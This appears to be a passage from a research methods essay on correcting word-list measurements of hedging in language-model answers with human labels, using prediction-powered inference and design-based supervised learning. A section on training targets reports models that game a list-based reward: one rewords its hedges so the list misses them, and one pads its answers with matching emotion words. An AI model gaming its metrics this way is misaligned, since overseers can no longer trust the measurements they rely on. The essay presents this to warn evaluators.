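Without correction, the judge put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead.

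The cause is the formula's denominator, recall + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for one that flags true and false cases equally often. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, and dividing by a number that close to zero greatly magnifies any error. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each model, and making weaker claims if J is low or differs between models.

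The formula also fails when there are too few labels. In the study of recommendations, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also can't correct the result when a method flags nothing. The judge in *Catching One in Five* found no faults in one set of conversations, although people confirmed 23, and the formula gave a rate of zero or less.

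When a method makes few errors, the correction matters mainly for low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with 87.1% recall and 96.8% specificity to decide whether two reviewers of a paper had made the same criticism. With these values, the formula corrects an observed rate of 5% to about 2%, because most of the flags at that rate are false, but it leaves a rate of 20% almost unchanged.

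### Prediction-powered inference

The formula above works only for yes-or-no labels, so it can't correct a score such as hedges per 100 words. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that can. It measures the average error on the labelled texts and subtracts it from the automatic result for all the others:

estimate = average automatic score on unlabelled texts − average of (automatic score − human score) on labelled texts

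Suppose the list flags 18.5% of 10,000 unlabelled answers from model B. People label 200 other answers and find hedges in 64 (32%), while the list flags 41 (20.5%). The list's average error is 20.5 − 32 = −11.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 18.5 + 11.5 = 30%. This is lower than the 32% from the human labels alone because the list flags a larger share of the labelled sample than of the unlabelled answers, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more hedging than usual.

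The basic method assumes that the labelled texts are a random sample of the same material and that researchers finished the list before using the labels. If they use the labels to add phrases the list missed and then test it on the same texts, the list will seem better than it is. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve a similar problem for programs that learn from the labelled data, by training and testing on different parts of it in turn. People who edit a list by hand can't forget the texts they have already read, so it is simpler to revise the list on one sample and test it on another.

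Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their confidence intervals contain the true value as often as they should, however bad the automatic scores are. Better scores make the intervals narrower. The researchers demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy, ecology and protein research. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adds a setting that gives the automatic scores less weight when they are less useful.

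The size of the benefit depends on the list. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for the two invented models, with 200 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers from each. The correction in the second row uses separate error rates.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points | ±9.0 points |
| Recall and specificity correction | ±5.4 points | ±10.3 points | ±11.6 points |
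| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points | ±5.8 points | ±7.2 points |

For model B, the rate corrected with the formula is less precise than an estimate from the 200 labels alone. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the formula for yes-or-no labels. The formula lets researchers reuse known error rates without labelling more texts, but this is safe only if those rates also hold for the new model.

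Even the best method in the table could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. Reducing its margin of error on the gap to 3 points would take about 1,300 labels per model, compared with about 1,800 without the word list.

### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to explain hedging as well as measure it, for example by using regression to test whether it depends on a question's topic. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) developed design-based supervised learning for such analyses in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The method mainly requires that researchers know each text's chance of being selected for human labelling and that every text has some chance. These chances can differ, so researchers could label a larger share of long answers, for instance, if they record how they chose them.

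The method has four steps:

1. Select texts for labelling, each with a known probability π.
2. Train a program on some of the labelled texts to predict the human label from the list's result and other features, such as length. Use it to make a prediction g for texts outside its training data, and rotate until every text has a prediction.
3. Replace each text's label with a corrected value.
4. Run the regression on the corrected values.

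If Y is the human label (1 for hedged, 0 for unhedged), the corrected value is

corrected value = g + (Y − g) / π for a labelled text

corrected value = g for an unlabelled text

Suppose there are 1,000 answers without a match, and people label a random 2% of them, or 20. The program predicts a 20% chance of hedging for each answer, but people find hedges in 6 of the 20. The 980 unlabelled answers keep the value 0.2. Each labelled answer with a hedge gets 0.2 + 0.8/0.02 = 40.2, and each one without gets 0.2 − 0.2/0.02 = −9.8. These values make no sense for single answers, but their average is

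(980 × 0.2 + 6 × 40.2 − 14 × 9.8) / 1,000 = 0.30

This is the rate people found, even though the program's prediction was wrong. Each labelled answer represents 50 answers, so its correction counts 50 times.

Egami and colleagues first showed how misleading uncorrected labels can be. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested their method on 18 collections of text. For most of these, they estimated how common each category was, using labels from a language model and 100 human labels. Two of the results show what the method can do:

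| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's labels | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Intervals containing the true value, model's labels only | 0.6% | 0% |
| Intervals containing the true value, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, human labels only | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 points | 4.9 points |

The correction made the intervals reliable in both cases. But for toxicity, where the model's labels were poor, it was hardly more accurate than the human labels alone, and a bad word list would add just as little to the human labels.

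*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four collections of text. Design-based supervised learning was more accurate on average but less consistent. On a collection about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't identify why. They used at least 200 human labels because both methods became unstable with fewer. Egami and colleagues got good results with 100, but mostly for simple percentages, while this comparison estimated five values in each regression.

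Both methods treat the human labels as correct. This is a problem for hedging, because people often disagree about whether a sentence is hedged. If the labellers consistently overlook a kind of hedge, the corrected result will leave it out too.

### When a list becomes a training target

A list can stop working if a developer uses it in training. Suppose that model B is a new version of model A, and the developer has penalised it for words such as "perhaps" and "might". Model B now writes "I can't confirm this" instead. It still hedges in 30% of its answers, but the list's recall falls from 80% to 50%. The observed rate therefore falls from 27.5% to 18.5%, which would look to the developer like the improvement they had trained for.

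*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) used a penalty of this kind when training a model to describe images, to discourage it from using vague phrases like "possibly" or "red or orange" to avoid errors. Each caption could have one match per 90 words without a penalty, and each further match multiplied its reward by about 0.905. A 270-word caption with eight matches would exceed its allowance by five and keep 61% of its reward.

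Matches made up 0.89% of the words in captions from the model trained with the penalty, compared with 1.75% without it. But the researchers measured this with the same list they had used in training, and they acknowledge that models may learn to hedge in ways the list doesn't capture. The captions were hardly more accurate with the penalty. They averaged 1.52 false claims with it and 1.60 without it, and 0.80 missing facts with it and 0.76 without it.

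The list may also have discouraged ordinary descriptions. It includes "around" as an approximator, so "a fence around the garden" might count as a hedge.

A model can also learn to add listed words. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to recognise emotions and rewarded it when its words matched human labels. The model began to write long answers full of emotion words, because each extra word was another chance to match and synonyms were not penalised. Training then needed a penalty for length. A reward based on counting hedges would have the same weakness, though the paper is not evidence about hedges.

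Training can favour hedges even if nobody intends it to. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model, a program that scores answers to help train other models. It learned from pairs of answers in which the preferred, politer one had 37% more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedges then rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The preferred answers were also longer and often had exclamation marks, so hedges may not have caused all of this change. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might still learn to hedge more without becoming less sure.

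The risk is smaller if the reward depends on something besides the words. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If p is its chance of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only if

p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when the penalty λ is 1 and 90% when it is 9. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would score zero. But two models with the same knowledge could use the phrase at very different rates because their developers chose different penalties, so comparing those rates wouldn't show which model knew more.

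*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence by sampling its answers repeatedly, and uses a fixed table to choose a hedge for each level. It then trains the model on answers with these hedges added. A word list could be more informative for a model trained this way, because the training ties each hedge to the model's estimated confidence. Researchers would still have to check that this link holds for new questions.

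After any training that might affect hedging, researchers need new human labels, because the recall measured before training may no longer apply. They could also keep a second list that the developer never uses in training. If matches fall on the training list but rise on the second one, the model has probably changed its vocabulary more than its caution.

### When is a list enough?

A list is enough when the question is about the words themselves, and it can do more with the help of human labels:

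| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Count a stock phrase, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" | A list |
| Find passages for people to read | A list, if missing some is acceptable |
| Compare how often two models hedge | A list and human labels for each model |
| Decide whose doubt a hedge expresses, or which claim it covers | A judge or human readers |
| Measure how sure a whole answer sounds | Human ratings, or a judge tested against them |
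| Decide whether one particular answer is hedged | A human reader, or a judge if some errors are acceptable |

The correction methods don't help with the last task because they correct averages without showing which answers the list got wrong. Judges make mistakes too, so researchers should validate them with the same procedure.

A more complicated method can also work like a word list if it mainly responds to hedges. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests for this in a program that reads a model's answer and estimates whether it is right. Removing hedges from every answer raised the program's AUC by only 0.0015, and adding them lowered it by 0.0185. The researchers conclude that the program isn't simply detecting hedges. However, AUC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it would stay the same if adding "maybe" to every answer lowered all the scores by the same amount. Adding hedges to a random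 half of the answers would be a stricter test, because a program that relied on hedges would then rank those answers lower.
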